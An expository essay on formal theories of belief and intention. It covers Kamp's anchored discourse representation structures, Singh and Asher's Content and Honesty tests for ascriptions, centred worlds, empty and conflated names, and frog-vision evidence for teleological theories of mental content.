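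For beliefs about particular things, Kamp added two kinds of anchor. Suppose that someone is holding a cup, believes that it contains coffee and wants the coffee to be still warm. With i standing for the person, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents this state as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

- internal anchor: [x: cup(x), hold(i, x)]
- belief: [y: contains(x, y), coffee(y)]
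- desire: [: warm(y)]
- external anchor: x ↦ c, where c is the actual cup

Kamp's *internal anchor* is how the person thinks of the cup, namely as a cup she is holding. The *external anchor* is the link between her thought and the cup itself, like the link between Ann's thought and her well.

The belief has no truth condition on its own, because x is not one of its referents and needs a value from elsewhere. The external anchor assigns the cup c to x, and the belief is true if that assignment can be extended to y, that is, if there is some coffee in c. So the belief is singular about the cup but general about the coffee. The desire uses the y introduced in the belief. If the person stopped believing that there was coffee in the cup, the "it" in her desire that it be warm would have no antecedent.

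Nicholas Asher had already applied discourse representation theory to belief in 1986, including to Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, who thinks that "Londres" is pretty and "London" is not. Pierre's beliefs contain the conditions "pretty(x)" and "¬[: pretty(y)]". An embedding function could verify both by assigning different cities to x and y, which is why Pierre can't find the mistake by reflection. The external anchor assigns London to both x and y, so no function that agrees with the anchor can verify both conditions. Barwise and Perry gave the same diagnosis, but here it follows from the definition of truth.

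A year later Asher took up a harder case from the philosopher Peter Geach. Hob believes that a witch killed his cow, and Nob believes that the same witch blighted his mare. There are no witches, so a shared external anchor can't explain how both men are thinking of the same one. Anchors explain a lot about shared reference, but a theory of attitudes needs another way to link Hob's belief to Nob's.

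In *Introduction to MSDRT*, Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester (2022) distinguish live anchors from dormant ones and include plans in the theory.

### Branching futures

Munindar Singh and Asher extended this approach to intentions. They presented an early version in a conference paper, *Towards a formal theory of intentions* (1990), and the full theory in *A logic of intentions and beliefs*. Standard possible-worlds logics treat agents as perfect reasoners. Singh and Asher wanted to avoid this assumption while still relating an agent's internal states to the world objectively.

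Every sentence of the formal language is a discourse representation structure (DRS). Some have the form "x Believes L" or "x Intends L", where L is another DRS. Since L can itself ascribe an attitude, the language can express that one person intends another to believe something. Such intentions matter in conversation, because a speaker who gives a reason for a claim evidently wants the listener to accept the claim. *Intentions and Information in Discourse* makes this point and recommends a later relative of Kamp's theory for representing these intentions, because the same basic structures can represent both what people say and what they think.

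The temporal part of the language resembles CTL*, a logic that computer scientists use to describe how programs can behave. It can distinguish what will happen whatever anyone does from what merely could happen. In *A logic of intentions and beliefs*, a model contains possible worlds, times, a relation of earlier and later, and a set of agents. It also has functions that give each agent a *cognitive state* at each world and time, and that state is a DRS too.

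*Group Intentions* (Singh, 1990), from the same period, models each world as having one past but many possible futures. Agents' actions affect which future occurs, as do other events. A *scenario* is a single branch that starts at a given moment and never ends. To construct one, Singh takes an endless sequence of later and later times, with no time beyond them all, and fills in every time between them. This works whether time is continuous or discrete. Only one of the scenarios that start at a given moment will happen.

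Suppose that Ann's well is dry at noon and she wants to fill her bucket. She has three possible futures:

- A: she walks to the next village, the rope there holds, and she fills the bucket
- B: she walks to the next village, but the rope breaks and the bucket stays empty
- C: she goes home with an empty bucket

All three scenarios begin at the same moment. Under Singh and Asher's definition, a belief selects the scenarios in which it is true at the start, so Ann's belief that her well is dry selects A, B and C. It rules out only scenarios that start from a different possible situation, with water in the well. An intention selects the scenarios that lead to its fulfilment, so Ann's intention to fill the bucket selects A but not B or C. Beliefs about the present distinguish between possible situations, while intentions also distinguish between the futures that could follow from the same situation.

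### Two tests for an ascription

Singh and Asher define two functions that together determine whether an ascription is true. *Content* gives the scenarios that the ascribed attitude selects, and it uses embedding functions to represent the anchors. *Honesty* compares the structure of the ascription with the agent's cognitive state. (The name has nothing to do with whether the agent tells the truth.) As *A logic of intentions and beliefs* defines it, where CS is the cognitive state:

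- Honesty(x Believes K, CS) = the set of pairs (π, L) such that L is a part of CS, and "x Believes K" matches L when π renames its variables

The definition for intentions is similar. The renaming is necessary because the letters in a DRS are arbitrary. An observer who writes z for Ann's well may be right about her belief even if her own state uses w.

The theory doesn't require that the agent's mind contain a sentence corresponding to the ascription. It requires only that the content of the ascribed belief or intention approximate the content of the agent's mental state. A simplified version is enough to see how the two functions work. In this version, an ascription is true if some part L of the agent's cognitive state passes two tests:

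- **Content:** every scenario that L selects is also one that the ascription selects
- **Honesty:** the ascription matches L under some renaming of variables

Ann's cognitive state at noon includes "Ann Believes [: dry(w)]" and "Ann Intends [: full(b)]". The anchors assign her well to w and her bucket to b.

A neighbour points to Ann's well and says that Ann believes it is dry. The ascription is "Ann Believes [: dry(z)]", with her well assigned to z. It passes the Content test because it selects the same scenarios as her own belief, those that begin with that well dry. It also passes the Honesty test because renaming z as w turns "dry(z)" into "dry(w)", which is part of her state.

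The neighbour adds that Ann intends to fill her bucket. This is written "Ann Intends [: full(z)]", with the bucket now assigned to z. Both the ascription and Ann's own intention select scenario A but not B or C. Renaming z as b produces a match, and the ascription is true.

Other ascriptions pass only one test:

| Ascription | Part of Ann's state | Content | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann believes that her well is dry | dry(w) | passes | passes |
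| Ann believes that Beth's well is dry | dry(w) | fails | passes |
| Ann believes that if her well is not dry, 37 is not prime | dry(w) | passes | fails |
| Ann intends to fill her bucket | full(b) | passes | passes |
| Ann intends to make her bucket heavier | full(b) | passes | fails |

The ascription about Beth's well has the right structure but a different anchor, so it selects different scenarios. The ascription about 37 selects the right scenarios, but nothing in Ann's state has the form of a conditional or refers to a number. The bucket gets heavier in every scenario in which Ann fills it, but she doesn't intend to make it heavier and may even dread carrying it home.

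Singh's own theory in *Group Intentions* has no test like Honesty. Under it, an agent intends whatever must come about if it carries out its strategy successfully. This excludes some unwanted intentions. An agent that loads paper into a printer has to pick up a ream, but it didn't intend to pick up the particular one it chose, because another would have done. But if it can't load the paper without pulling out the tray, it counts as intending to pull out the tray. Singh accepts this result for an outside observer, as he does in *Multiagent Systems*, but he also shows how to avoid it, by listing in the model which condition each strategy is for. He notes that the approach he developed with Asher could compare the structures of the conditions instead, but considers it too complex to include.

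The printer example also shows why intentions need placeholders without anchors. An agent can intend to take a ream of paper and put it in the tray before choosing a particular ream. The word "it" then corresponds to a discourse referent with no external anchor, and the agent can fulfil the intention with any ream. Hunsberger and Ortiz later developed a similar data structure, the Dynamic Intention Structure, to represent the content of intentions.

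The two tests also give a sensible result for Quine's Ralph, who thinks that the man in the brown hat is a spy and the man at the beach is not. His cognitive state contains "spy(u)" and "¬[: spy(v)]", and both u and v are anchored to Ortcutt. To say that Ralph believes Ortcutt both is and is not a spy, we would use one variable, z, for both halves. This ascription selects no scenarios, and neither do Ralph's two beliefs taken together, so it passes the Content test. But to match Ralph's state, the renaming would have to replace z with u in one place and v in the other. A function can't do this, so the ascription fails the Honesty test and, as Quine wanted, Ralph has not contradicted himself.

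### How far an agent's reasoning goes

This theory avoids logical omniscience because a consequence of an agent's beliefs can pass the Content test but fail the Honesty test. An example is the robot that couldn't open a lock because it couldn't factor 8,051. If its cognitive state contains that number and the rule for finding combinations, the ascription "the robot believes that the combination is 83" passes the Content test but fails the Honesty test, because no part of that state represents the combination as 83.

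In *A logic of intentions and beliefs*, how much an agent believes depends on what counts as a match. The matching relation reflects both the structure of the agent's internal states and its power to reason. If only exact copies match, apart from variable names, agents believe only what their states explicitly contain. A looser relation might allow a match that leaves out a condition, so that an agent whose state contains "dry(w)" and "deep(w)" together also believes that the well is dry. If every logical consequence counted as a match, agents would again be logically omniscient.

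The matching relation plays the same role as the inference rules in Konolige's deduction model. Singh and Asher's theory has the advantage that matching is not its only test for belief. In the simplified version, an agent can't count as believing something that doesn't follow from any part of its state, however generous the matching relation is. The theory also uses anchors to determine which things the agent's beliefs are about.

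Stalnaker's example of Angus, who may use a mental map to compare the distances between cities, is still a difficulty. Singh and Asher don't require a sentence in his head, so they can accept that he believes one city is closer than another. But they have to describe the map as a DRS and adopt a matching relation that connects two distances with a comparison between them. Whether that relation is right depends on which comparisons Angus can make easily, which is a question for psychology. Ascriptions would then depend on some facts about his mind that the people making them have never checked, though far fewer than if the ascriptions described his internal code.

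The same requirement creates a practical difficulty for engineers, because someone has to specify what each agent's cognitive state contains and how far the agent can reason from it. This information may not exist early in design or when an engineer is analysing somebody else's machine. An account based only on what agents do is easier to apply in such cases, even though it attributes too many intentions to them.

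### The minimal logic and its optional axioms

Singh and Asher give their language a deliberately weak logic. In *A logic of intentions and beliefs*, they say it represents the "minimal rationality" an agent must have for ascriptions of belief and intention to make sense. If an agent's states conformed to no principles, nothing would follow from saying that it believed or intended something, so it would be impossible to describe in these terms.

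The logic is *sound*, meaning that everything provable in it is true in all the models, so a proof about an agent can't depend on reasoning abilities that only some agents have. It is also *complete*, meaning that everything true in all the models has a proof. A principle without a proof must therefore fail in at least one model, and a designer who needs it to hold will have to build agents that satisfy it.

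Singh and Asher then discuss further axioms for agents that are more intelligent or whose intentions are more closely connected to their environment. For each axiom, they give a constraint on the models and state a soundness and completeness theorem relative to the models that meet it.

An axiom about belief can correspond to a constraint on models. For example, suppose a designer wants agents who believe two things together to believe each of them separately. This holds if the matching relation always allows one to drop a condition from a DRS, but it can fail if the relation allows only exact copies. The designer can therefore either state the principle as an axiom or use only models whose matching relation allows conditions to be dropped.

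A designer might want agents to intend only what is possible. The constraint is that whenever an agent's cognitive state contains an intention, at least one scenario starting at that moment fulfils it. Ann satisfies this constraint because scenario A fulfils her intention. If the well in the next village had collapsed overnight and there were no other water, she wouldn't satisfy it, though she would still set off with her bucket. The constraint is reasonable for a robot that always knows what it can do, but people don't always satisfy it. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) accepts that an agent may act on an intention it could never fulfil.

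### Keeping an intention

A model gives each agent a cognitive state at every moment, but an intention is of little use if it disappears a moment later. Someone who intends to be at the airport at six should still intend it when no taxi stops. Singh observes that such a person will try another street, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. A theory of intention therefore needs to account for commitment over time as well as what agents intend at a given moment.

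The best-known account when Singh was writing came from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. In their theory, an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. It may also drop an intention when the reason for it no longer holds. Singh's counterexample is Joe, who intends to go to Mars so that the history books will mention him. Joe gives up when he realises how unpleasant the training would be. He still thinks he could go and still wants to be in the history books, so under their theory he ought to persist.

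One could relax the rule so that agents keep an intention as long as it is worth having. Singh replies that this is true of any rational agent and makes intentions pointless, because the agent would have to keep checking whether each one was still worthwhile. People form intentions partly to avoid reconsidering everything at each step.

Singh proposes that an agent should decide how much an intention is worth when it adopts it, and put in that much effort before thinking again. He writes Commits(x, p, c) when agent x is committed to achieving p to degree c, and defines intention from it:

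- Intends(x, p) if and only if Commits(x, p, c) for some c greater than 0

The degree of commitment affects how long the agent keeps trying, but not whether it has the intention. The traveller might spend an hour and a taxi fare to get to the airport, but shouldn't hijack a bus. Singh says that his approach doesn't depend on any particular semantics for intentions, so it could supplement the logic he developed with Asher. The proposal fits limited agents well, but it doesn't specify what an agent should do if circumstances change drastically before it has used up its effort.

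The Honesty test is harder to apply to group intentions. In an example from Singh's *Group Intentions*, four Blue agents chase a Red agent around a grid, and they win if they occupy the four squares next to it. Each Blue agent intends only to reach its own square. Singh says the team nevertheless intends to win, even if its members don't know they are in a team. The team's strategy selects scenarios in which Blue wins, which is enough for Content. But no single agent's cognitive state includes the aim of surrounding Red. For the team's intention to pass the Honesty test, one would have to treat the four states together as the team's cognitive state and decide how four separate aims could match a single one.

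## Whether embedding functions can ignore anchors: sweating agents in two cities

The Content test in *A logic of intentions and beliefs* depends on anchors, such as the one that links Ann's thought to her well. Discourse representation theory originally had no anchors, since it counts a DRS as true if at least one embedding function verifies it. One could therefore try dropping the anchors and defining the content of a belief as the set of worlds in which its DRS is true. Given the meanings of the predicates, content would then depend only on the agent's internal structure.

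### Content with and without an anchor

One definition covers both theories. Let K be a DRS, and let f be a function that assigns individuals to some discourse referents, or to none:

- content of K under f = the set of worlds in which some embedding function that extends f verifies K

The *anchored content* of a belief is its content under the agent's actual anchor. Its *unanchored content* is its content when the anchor f is empty, so each discourse referent can take any value.

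An invented example shows how the two can differ. Amy is in an office in Austin and Ben is in an office in Boston. Both are sweating, and they are in exactly the same internal state, which includes this belief:

- [x: place(x), hot(x)]

Amy's anchor assigns the Austin office to x, and Ben's assigns the Boston office. Suppose that these are the only two places and that each is either hot or cool. There are then four possible worlds:

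| World | Austin | Boston | Unanchored content (both agents) | Amy's anchored content | Ben's anchored content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot | hot | true | true | true |
| 2 | hot | cool | true | true | false |
| 3 | cool | hot | true | false | true |
| 4 | cool | cool | false | false | false |

Without anchors, Amy's and Ben's beliefs have the same content, worlds 1, 2 and 3. With anchors, the content of Amy's belief is worlds 1 and 2, and the content of Ben's is worlds 1 and 3. Suppose that the actual world is world 2 and that Ben is sweating because he has a fever. His belief is false, because his office is cool. But the unanchored theory counts it as true, because Amy's office, more than a thousand miles away, is hot.

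If a defender of the unanchored theory says that Ben believes only that some place is hot, it is hard to see how anyone could disagree with him. Suppose a nurse walks into his office and thinks "it isn't hot in here". Without anchors, her belief is that some place is not hot, which is true in worlds 2, 3 and 4, so she and Ben would both be right in worlds 2 and 3. With anchors, her belief is true in worlds 2 and 4 and Ben's is true in worlds 1 and 3, so exactly one of them is right in each world.

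Writing the belief as "[: hot(x)]", with x missing from the list before the colon, doesn't help. Like the belief about the coffee in the cup, such a DRS has no truth condition without an anchor. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, compares such a DRS to an open formula of predicate logic, like "x is hot".

The same thing happens with intentions. Suppose that both offices are hot and that Amy and Ben each intend to cool the place. Four outcomes are possible, since each office may or may not become cool. Without anchors, each intention selects the three outcomes in which at least one office becomes cool. With anchors, Amy's intention selects the two in which her office becomes cool, and Ben's selects the two in which his does. If Amy's fan works and Ben's is broken, the unanchored theory implies that Ben's intention is fulfilled even though he is still sweating, so it can't explain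 why he looks for another fan.

These results fit the claim in *Singular beliefs and their ascriptions* that mind and world jointly produce the content of a singular belief and that neither has priority. The same essay holds that an ascription of such a belief states only which property the believer attributes to which object. "Ben believes that the Boston office is hot" would then be true however Ben thinks of the office. This amounts to keeping Singh and Asher's Content test and dropping Honesty, so it gives the right truth condition but doesn't convey what Amy and Ben have in common.

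### Three ways to do without anchors

One way to avoid anchoring x is to add a description. Perhaps each agent believes that the place where he or she is is hot:

- [x: place(x), in(i, x), hot(x)]

Here i stands for the agent, so it needs a value too. If i can take any value, the belief is that somebody is in a hot place, which is again true in worlds 1, 2 and 3, provided that Amy and Ben stay where they are. If i has to stand for Ben when the belief is Ben's, the content is worlds 1 and 3, which is correct, but then i is anchored to Ben.

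A purely general description, with no "I", "here" or "this", can't pick out a different office for each agent. Because Amy and Ben are internally alike, any such description in Amy's mind is also in Ben's. If "the office with a cracked window and a grey carpet" fits only the Austin office, it picks out that office for both of them. "The place where this sweating is happening" would pick out a different office for each, but only if "this" is anchored to a particular episode of sweating.

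Descriptions can also fail for a single agent. P. F. Strawson imagined that the universe might contain two regions exactly alike in every quality. Openshaw, in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, takes the case to suggest that without singular thoughts, people in such a universe could not have thoughts whose truth depended only on their own region. However much detail Ben added about his office, the description would fit its duplicate just as well.

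A logician could instead replace x with a constant, c, and let the model specify what c refers to. This works for one agent. But Amy and Ben are in the same state, so they have the same constant, and an ordinary model gives a constant only one referent. If c refers to the Austin office, Ben's belief is about Austin too. Giving the agents different constants would make their states differ in form, contrary to the example. The remaining option is to let the referent of c depend on which agent has it, but this requires a function from agents and constants to referents, which is an anchor.

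Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester put the anchors in the model in this way. For each agent at each world and time, their models supply a pair consisting of a description of the agent's mental state and a function, REF, from certain discourse referents in that state to the things they represent. The models needn't include the causal relations that connect the state to those things, but they must specify which things they are. Moving anchors into the model is a reasonable way to organise a logic, but someone still has to find out what the referents are.

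David Lewis's centred worlds, which the two-dimensional account of narrow content also uses, are a more serious alternative. The example has eight of these pairs of a world and an agent. The belief is true at a pair if the agent in that pair is in a hot place:

- centred content = {(1, Amy), (1, Ben), (2, Amy), (3, Ben)}

Amy's and Ben's beliefs both have this content, which contains four of the eight pairs. In world 2, Ben's belief is false because the pair (2, Ben) isn't in the set, and Amy's is true because (2, Amy) is.

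This gives the right truth values without an anchor for x, and it explains why both agents reach for a fan. But we still need to know whose belief it is to assess its truth, whereas in the anchored theory we need to know this to say what the content is. For this example, the choice between the two makes little substantive difference.

It matters more when people share information. Suppose Amy telephones Ben and tells him "it's hot here", and Ben believes her. He shouldn't adopt the centred content of her belief, since he would then think his own office was hot. Having the same centred content doesn't amount to agreeing either, because in world 2 Amy is right and Ben is wrong. Caie (2016) examines a more formal consequence, starting from a theorem by Robert Aumann. Roughly, Aumann showed that if two people start with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge between them how probable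 each now thinks a proposition is, they must think it equally probable. The theorem holds when all the propositions are uncentred, but Caie shows that its analogue fails for agents who also have centred ones.

If Ben's intention has the centred content that he be in a cool place, he can fulfil it by walking out into a cool corridor. To distinguish this from the intention to cool his office, the centre has to include a time as well as an agent, so that the intention can concern the place where Ben is *now*.

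Centring also provides only an agent and perhaps a time. Every other referent must be picked out by some relation to the agent. The office can be picked out as the one the agent is in. But Ben may remember another office that he once visited, without remembering when or where. The only relation that picks out that office may be that his memory came from it. Lewis accepted that beliefs about particular things require relations of this kind, which he called relations of acquaintance. These relations are much like what an anchor records, so centred worlds remove the need for an anchor in the simplest cases but require something very similar in the others.

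### Anchors that lead nowhere

The anchored theory has difficulties of its own when a thought seems to be about a particular thing but there is no such thing. Kamp's later work, which he calls Mental State Discourse Representation Theory, has more resources for these cases than the system of his 1990 essay. An agent's mental state now contains *entity representations* as well as beliefs, desires and intentions. Each entity representation has three parts:

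- a discourse referent, which the agent's beliefs and desires can use
- a DRS with information the agent treats as essential to the thing, such as that it is a city called "Paris"
- a set of internal anchors, which record how the agent came into contact with the thing

When Ben sees a chair, for example, he forms a representation with the internal anchor "see(i, x)", which changes to a past-tense record once he looks away. He can also form a representation of something by hearing someone else refer to it. If a friend says "I read a short story by Gogol" and Ben has never heard of Gogol, his new representation records that his friend used the name "Gogol" to refer to someone. Kamp calls this a *vicarious anchor*. It lets Ben have beliefs about Gogol through his friend's connection to the writer.

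Suppose that Ben's fever makes him hallucinate a heater in the corner of his office, and he believes that it is on:

- internal anchor: [y: heater(y), see(i, y)]
- belief: [: on(y)]
- external anchor: no value for y

Kamp calls the internal anchor in such a case a "false witness". The representation has no referent, so nothing supplies a value for y and, by the definition of anchored content, the belief has no well-defined content. This is also the usual view of singular thoughts, although Openshaw notes that some philosophers allow singular thoughts about things that don't exist. Letting y take any value would be worse, because Ben's belief would then be true if there were a heater on in Amy's office.

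But Ben walks to the corner to turn the heater off, and a belief with no content seems unable to explain that. Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester reply that an entity representation always makes a further, general belief available, which they call its *doxastic import*. Here it is the belief that there is a heater that Ben sees. When the belief that the heater is on draws on this general belief instead of on a referent, the resulting content is that Ben sees a heater that is on. This content has a truth condition and is false. Ben would also have believed it if the heater had been real, so it explains why he would have acted the same way in either case. It is close to what internalists mean by narrow content, and like centred content it still needs a value for i.

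Only some internal anchors contribute to the doxastic import. Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester divide each set of anchors into live ones, which the agent can currently bring to mind, and dormant ones. Suppose that Ben met his friend Julia at a party and has since forgotten the occasion. The party still helps connect him to her, and his beliefs are still about her, but he can no longer use the party to work out who else might know her. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't solve another problem, which Kamp admits. If every recognition adds an anchor, the set for someone Ben meets every day will become implausibly large.

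Ben might instead have been looking at a real metal cupboard and taken it for a heater. The philosopher François Recanati would say that Ben's belief is about the cupboard because he is in contact with it, however wrong his information about it is. Kamp has suggested a stricter requirement, that the referent must be related to the agent in the way the internal anchor describes. The cupboard meets this requirement if the anchor records only that Ben sees something, but not if it records that he sees a heater. Recanati's answer seems better, since Ben would say "oh, it's a cupboard" when he got closer, not "the heater has gone".

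### Names without bearers and bearers without anchors

In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. There is no such planet. Yet it seems true that he believed Vulcan was closer to the sun than Mercury, and false that he believed it was farther away.

Singh and Asher's two tests don't fully explain this. Since "Vulcan" has no referent, Le Verrier's belief and both ascriptions select no scenarios, so Content doesn't distinguish the ascriptions. Honesty distinguishes them because "closer" and "farther" give them different structures. But Honesty allows any renaming of variables, so a child's belief that Santa is on his way, "coming(s)", has the same structure as the ascription "the child believes that Vulcan is on its way". Anchors would normally rule out this match, but there are none here.

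Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester add links between one person's representations and another's. Le Verrier's representation of Vulcan has an internal anchor that contains the definition he used to introduce the name. His followers acquired vicarious anchors from him. A present-day speaker who knows that the planet doesn't exist also has a representation of Vulcan, but marks it as not real. The speaker can still link it to Le Verrier's representation, which Le Verrier marked as real, without implying that either refers to anything. Given this link, the speaker's ascription of a belief to Le Verrier is correct if it accurately describes the belief Le Verrier associated with his own representation.

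This answers the question about Santa, because the child's representation has the wrong history. It might also help with Hob and Nob, who seem to be thinking of the same witch even though there are no witches. But Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester suspect that representations without referents are very hard to link unless people have a name for the supposed thing, and Hob and Nob may not have one. They also say that their account of Vulcan leaves several points uncertain. Still, it offers a way to explain how people's thoughts can share a subject through causal links between their minds when there is no object for the anchors to reach.

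An ascription can also name a real person to whom the believer has no anchor. In an example from Openshaw, the Queen decides to give a medal to the best spy on one of six continents, and her assistant M chooses the continent by rolling a die. The winner is Bond, but the Queen knows only that M has selected someone. At the ceremony, which she doesn't attend, M says "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero", and this seems true.

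The Queen's state contains something like "[z: selected(z), hero(z)]", which selects worlds in which the chosen spy is a hero. In some of those worlds the die fell differently and Bond is a coward, so the ascription fails the Content test if "Bond" is anchored to Bond. Hawthorne and Manley take such examples to show that people can have singular thoughts about things with which they have no special causal or epistemic connection. In reply, Openshaw maintains that singular thought requires such a connection and questions the assumption that a true report of this form always reports a singular thought.

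Openshaw's response is more plausible. If the die had landed on another number, the Queen would have been in the same state of mind, just as Sally would have been if a different happy visitor had been at Disneyland. M uses the name "Bond" because the audience knows who won. The case is still a problem for Singh and Asher's theory, because it shows that ordinary speakers sometimes accept ascriptions that the Content test rejects.

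### Two things taken for one

An anchor can also fail by leading to too many things. For example, there are two famous musicians called John Williams. One composed the music for *Star Wars* and conducted the Boston Pops, and the other is a classical guitarist. Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester report that they once thought one man had done all of this, at a time when people often heard music without seeing pictures of the performers.

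Some anchors in their representation of John Williams led to the composer and others to the guitarist. They describe such a set of anchors as "hopelessly corrupted" and hardly better than none. They are in the same position as Barwise and Perry's cook, because REF can't assign both men to one discourse referent. The belief "John Williams is a musician" would then have no singular content, although both men are musicians.

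That seems too severe. One could instead evaluate the belief twice, once with each man as the value of x, and call it true if it is true both times and false if it is false both times:

| Belief | x = composer | x = guitarist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is a musician | true | true | true |
| x wrote the music for *Star Wars* | true | false | neither |
| x wrote the music for *Star Wars* and is a famous guitarist | false | false | false |

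Hartry Field proposed a similar rule for scientific terms that turn out to conflate two quantities. It replaces the single anchor with a set of possible anchors and leaves the rest of the definition unchanged. The middle row may still look wrong, because someone who had just been listening to the film score would seem to be right. In that case, it would be natural to give more weight to the anchor the person was relying on at the time.

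When people discover a mistake like this, they have to split one representation into two and decide which one each piece of information belongs to. Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester point out that some of the information may be true of neither man and have to be discarded. For instance, a person who thought that "John Williams" had an astonishing range of talents would have to give up that belief.

### Imagining that things are otherwise

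So far, the information in an internal anchor has fitted the agent's other attitudes. The philosopher Dilip Ninan raised a problem about cases where it doesn't. Lucy doesn't realise that Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain, and she believes that Twain is famous and Clemens is not. She then imagines the reverse. Recanati holds that people think about things through *mental files*, each of which collects information about one thing. Lucy's Clemens file contains "not famous", so it is unclear how she can use it to imagine that Clemens is famous.

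Emar Maier replies with a system based on Kamp's, in which the anchors are separate from the attitudes:

- internal anchors: [x: named(x, Twain)] and [y: named(y, Clemens)]
- belief: [: famous(x), ¬[: famous(y)]]
- imagination: [: ¬[: famous(x)], famous(y)]
- external anchor: x and y ↦ the same man

The information about fame is part of Lucy's belief and doesn't interfere with what she imagines. Maier calls the content under the external anchor the wide content. With this content, the belief and the imagined situation are each contradictory, since no man is both famous and not famous. Maier also defines a narrow content, which replaces the external anchor with Lucy's internal anchors and centred worlds. In the worlds that fit what Lucy believes, one man is called Twain and another is called Clemens, so neither attitude is contradictory.

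Separating anchors from attitudes isn't enough to handle another of Ninan's cases. Ralph sees a man for the first time and imagines never having seen him. The internal anchor is that Ralph sees x, and he imagines that he doesn't see x. If the content of his imagining had to include the internal anchor, he would be imagining a man whom he both sees and doesn't see.

Maier avoids this by using the internal anchor only to find the man. Take any centred world c that is compatible with Ralph's beliefs. In c there is someone whom Ralph sees, and a function f assigns that person to x. What Ralph imagines, given c, must then satisfy this condition:

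- every world that Ralph imagines relative to c is in the content of [: ¬[: see(i, x)]] under f

The person assigned to x stays the same, but Ralph doesn't have to see him in the imagined worlds. If Ralph's beliefs allow several possibilities, the procedure is repeated for each.

This solution depends on Maier's assumption, taken from Ninan, that there is a fact about what Ralph would imagine if he were certain that he was in c. Such facts may be hard to establish, since someone whose beliefs became much more definite might imagine something different. Maier also simplifies the system by allowing only one DRS for each type of attitude and ignoring how one attitude can depend on another. But his treatment of Ralph shows that even an account of what goes on inside an agent's head can need the definition of content under f. The internal anchor determines f by picking out a man in each world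 that Ralph thinks he might be in. What Ralph imagines is then about that man, whether or not the description Ralph used to find him still fits.

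## What ties an internal state to its referent: the dispute over the frog

An anchor function can assign a certain man to the x in Ralph's thought, but it doesn't explain why x stands for him rather than someone else. Philosophers explaining such links often start with frogs, because a frog's visual states are much simpler than Ralph's thoughts and biologists have studied them closely. Israel took Kermit's visual state to represent a fly. But frogs also snap at pellets, so perhaps the state represents food, or any small dark moving thing.

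### What frogs and toads respond to

A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, and it will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) looked for the reason in the signals the eye sends to the brain. They opened a small flap of bone in a frog's skull and placed an electrode among the fibres of the optic nerve, or in the tectum, the part of the brain where those fibres end. They then used magnets to move objects over the inner surface of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the frog's eye.

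Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used discs, squares and strips, and found four main groups of fibres. The first responded to sharp edges, moving or still; the second to small dark objects with a curved outline; the third to moving edges; and the fourth to dimming.

The researchers were most interested in the fibres that respond to small dark objects. Such a fibre fired when a disc up to 3° wide crossed its part of the visual field (1° is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). It didn't fire when the lights went on or off. When an 8° square crossed a field about 7° wide, the fibre didn't respond if an edge entered first, but responded well if a corner did. Nor did it fire when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized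 object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but the name is misleading because the fibres responded just as readily to a disc on a magnet. Later recordings showed that no type of retinal cell in frogs or toads responds only to prey, and that the brain combines signals from several types.

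In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, the zoologist Ewert summarises decades of experiments on this later stage. He and his colleagues moved black shapes around a common toad at a constant speed and counted how often it turned towards them. Up to a point, toads treated a shape as prey if it was long in the direction of movement (a "worm"), but not if it was long across that direction (an "antiworm"). A horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down, so toads respond to the relation between shape and movement, not just to the shape.

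Ewert's group also recorded from cells in the tectum, of a type called T5.2, while toads moved about freely:

| Situation | Cell | Toad |
|---|---|---|
| "Worm" stripe | fires rapidly | turns towards the stripe or snaps |
| "Antiworm" stripe | fires once or twice | stays still |
| "Worm" stripe, but the toad is inattentive | fires weakly | doesn't respond |
| Either stripe, after damage to a nearby region, the pretectal thalamus | fires very rapidly | tries to catch it |

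Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells makes a toad perform prey-catching movements when no prey is present. Even so, Ewert warns against calling them worm detectors, because they respond "preferably but not exclusively" to wormlike objects. In his view, their output measures the probability that an object belongs to the toad's category of prey.

These experiments show what causes the state and what the state causes, but not what it represents. Henry caused Kermit's state, but so did the light reflected from Henry and the pattern on Kermit's retina, so causation alone doesn't settle which of them the state is about. Ewert found that in freely moving toads, cells in the retina respond according to an object's apparent size, while cells in the tectum respond according to its actual size. The state in the tectum therefore follows the object more closely than it follows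 the image. It is harder to say whether that state represents the object as a fly, as food or as something dark.

### Five accounts of what the state represents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why a state can't simply represent whatever causes it. If someone sees a crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper caused the "cat" thought. On this theory, the thought would then represent cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake. Likewise, if a pellet made the frog snap, the frog's state would represent flies or pellets. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and a theory of content has to solve it by specifying which causes determine what a state represents.

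*Teleological* theories use biological functions to tie an internal state to its referent. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever evolution, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart that fails still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating a fly even when it is responding to something else.

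Fred Dretske developed this idea from a notion of information much like Rosenschein's, on which a state *indicates* a condition if, given the right background, it never occurs without that condition. He then defines representation roughly as follows:

- R represents C if and only if evolution or learning recruited R to indicate C and to cause a certain movement

Dretske saw that this definition can leave content unsettled. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, the function of the frog's state could be to indicate food or a passing dark shape.

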